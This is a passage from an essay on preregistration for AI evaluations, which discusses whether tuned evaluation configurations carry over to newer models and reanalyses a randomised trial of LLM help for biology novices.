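The diary result needs care because, with 100 pairs, a rate of 53% could easily arise by chance. Significance at the usual 5% level requires 59%, which only 2 of the 44 hacks reached. Many of the others may have been chance results, which would often disappear on a second try even without a protocol.

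A more informative comparison is with the ordinary rate. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the 53% bar. Configurations that had crossed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time. Tuning on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, as the protocol intends. With the peer reviews, some of the advantage remained, since 26% of hacks carried over, compared with an ordinary rate of 12%.

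Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Seven results from one new model are weak evidence on their own. The plan also had a small gap, because the registration did not name GPT-5.4 among the pilot models. If the comparison starts from GPT-5.3 instead, all five configurations that had worked on it failed on Grok 4.20, so the gap didn't make their result look stronger.

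A researcher might try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The blocking rate stayed at 60% or higher with either strategy. Waiting for a newer model without preregistering would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that worked.

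This protocol suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. An evaluator comparing models A and B can't replace A with its successor, because the claim is about A.

### A null result with several more attractive alternatives

A fixed endpoint matters most when the primary result is disappointing but the other results are not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The trial assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human guidance. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

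The registered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Without that endpoint, a writer could have chosen from many results to present as the main finding.

| Possible headline | Result | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't help novices finish the work | 5.2% against 6.6% (P = 0.759) | Primary |
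| Models may help with growing cells | 68.8% against 55.3% (P = 0.059) | Secondary |
| Models help regular attenders grow cells | 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025) | Secondary, in a smaller group |
| Model users got further at 21 of 22 steps | Higher completion at every step but one | Exploratory |
| Models raise success on a typical task 1.4 times | 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 | Post hoc |

Someone could have led with any of the last three to warn people about AI and biological weapons, or with the internet group's better performance to reassure them.

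The primary result doesn't show that models are useless to novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but far fewer participants finished than the trial needed. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large disadvantage. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

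The secondary results suggest where models might help. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. This supports a specific hypothesis for a new trial, but doesn't establish an effect on cell growth. With Holm's correction across the four secondary tasks, the smallest p-value would have to be 0.0125 or less for significance, and even the regular attenders' 0.025 is above that. Hong and colleagues are therefore a little too confident when they write in their discussion that access to models "did improve cell culture performance".

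Their estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit combines all five tasks in one statistical model, which makes sense when each task has few successes. They label the analysis as post hoc. The interval around the estimate includes the possibility of no benefit. The interval is most useful as a rough upper limit, since it makes an average benefit much above 2.6-fold unlikely for these participants and models.

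The researchers registered the trial before it began. They registered the detailed analysis plan after it started, but before anyone doing the analysis knew who was in which group. After the trial ended, and still before learning the groups, they lowered the threshold for success at producing a virus, so the change counts as an amendment.

### When the registered metric is a poor one

A common objection to preregistration is that it can commit researchers to a bad measure. In Hong and colleagues' study, for example, so few participants completed the core sequence that the endpoint could hardly have detected anything short of a very large effect. Counting the steps each person reached would have been more sensitive.

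Changing the measure after seeing which group did better on it would have been worse, though. The researchers can still report the better measure, with an honest label, and make it primary next time. They could also have registered a fallback, such as making the number of steps reached the primary endpoint if fewer than 20 people across both groups combined completed the sequence. Nine did, so the fallback would have applied. Because the rule uses only the combined total, the researchers could have applied it without learning which group was ahead.

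A larger pilot might have revealed the problem earlier. Hong and colleagues did run pilot tests and consult experts, but both led them to expect easier tasks. Even a careful plan can be wrong, and researchers then often have to conclude that the study can't answer its main question.

### Exploratory work

Much AI research doesn't start with a hypothesis. Someone runs a new model, notices odd behaviour and tries to understand it. Requiring a registered plan at that point would be silly. Journals or conferences that are strict about preregistration could also push researchers towards safe questions with predictable answers.

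The rule on primary metrics applies only when an evaluator claims to have confirmed something. An evaluator who is comparing A and B but doesn't yet know what to measure could explore freely on 300 of the 1,000 tasks, then register a plan for the other 700. The standard error of the difference between pass rates would rise from about 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points, which is a modest loss of precision.

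### Public benchmarks and fast-moving models

The objection that benchmarks are public is harder to answer. An evaluator may already have run A and B on the test before registering a plan, and a timestamp can't show this. AsPredicted, a registry for research plans, asks whether the data already exist, but it relies on an honest answer. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted also blocks near-duplicate plans, which makes it harder to keep several plans in reserve.

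The practical solution for a claim about particular agents is to test them on new tasks. The evaluator can write the tasks after registering the plan, or an outside group can keep them private until then. Both options take extra work. An evaluator who can use only a public benchmark should state which results they had already seen, and treat the comparison as exploratory if those results include the primary metric. This would rule out confirmatory claims for many current comparisons, which seems right to me.

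AI models also change faster than most research plans. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants in the model group could use both. The trial therefore tested access to three companies' leading models over one summer, rather than any single version. That is a sensible thing to test with novices, but the result may not hold for later models.

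A plan can specify a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. Thomas and colleagues estimate that someone who registered on a random day in their study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible release. The rule must also cover models that don't work. Their rule excluded any model with more than 50% invalid outputs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave no usable results on the food diaries. Such a rule is hard to write because companies keep adding and retiring model families, and an outsider has to be able to tell which releases qualify.

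### Good plans for bad ideas

Hullman's experience with the retracted paper made her doubt that preregistration leads to better science. She now thinks researchers should use it if they find it helpful but shouldn't expect it to make their results solid. She takes the same position in her later paper on AI reviewers. Another commenter on her post defends preregistration on narrower grounds, arguing that it makes impressive results harder to get from a weak study and so gives people less reason to run one.

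A preregistered evaluation can still measure the wrong thing. I find this the most important objection, because it is true and the usual reply concedes it. A perfectly registered comparison of A and B is no use to a hospital if the 1,000 tasks are all about building websites. Registration prevents the selection of a favourable result, but someone still has to ask whether the tasks, the metric and the claim make sense, and a registration badge may make readers less likely to ask.

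### Who checks

Goldacre and colleagues showed that researchers can easily ignore a registration nobody checks, even when they publish in reputable journals with written policies. There is no reason to expect better from AI developers. If a leaderboard's organizers accepted registered plans but never read them, developers could earn a badge by doing very little.

Checking published results against preregistrations should at least take less work than in medicine. The trials in COMPare had an average of 12 secondary outcomes each, often worded differently in the registry and the paper, and people had to read everything. An AI evaluation with one primary metric can record the metric, the scorer's version and the decision rule in a file. Software could then compare that file with the published result and detect a different metric or a changed threshold within seconds. A person would still have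 to check the headline against the metric.

Someone needs to be responsible for checking reported results against the preregistration. The journals in COMPare left this to authors, registries and readers, and most of the errors stayed in print. A benchmark's maintainer could refuse to list a result until the check is complete, which would be a much stronger remedy than a correction letter published after a median delay of 99 days.
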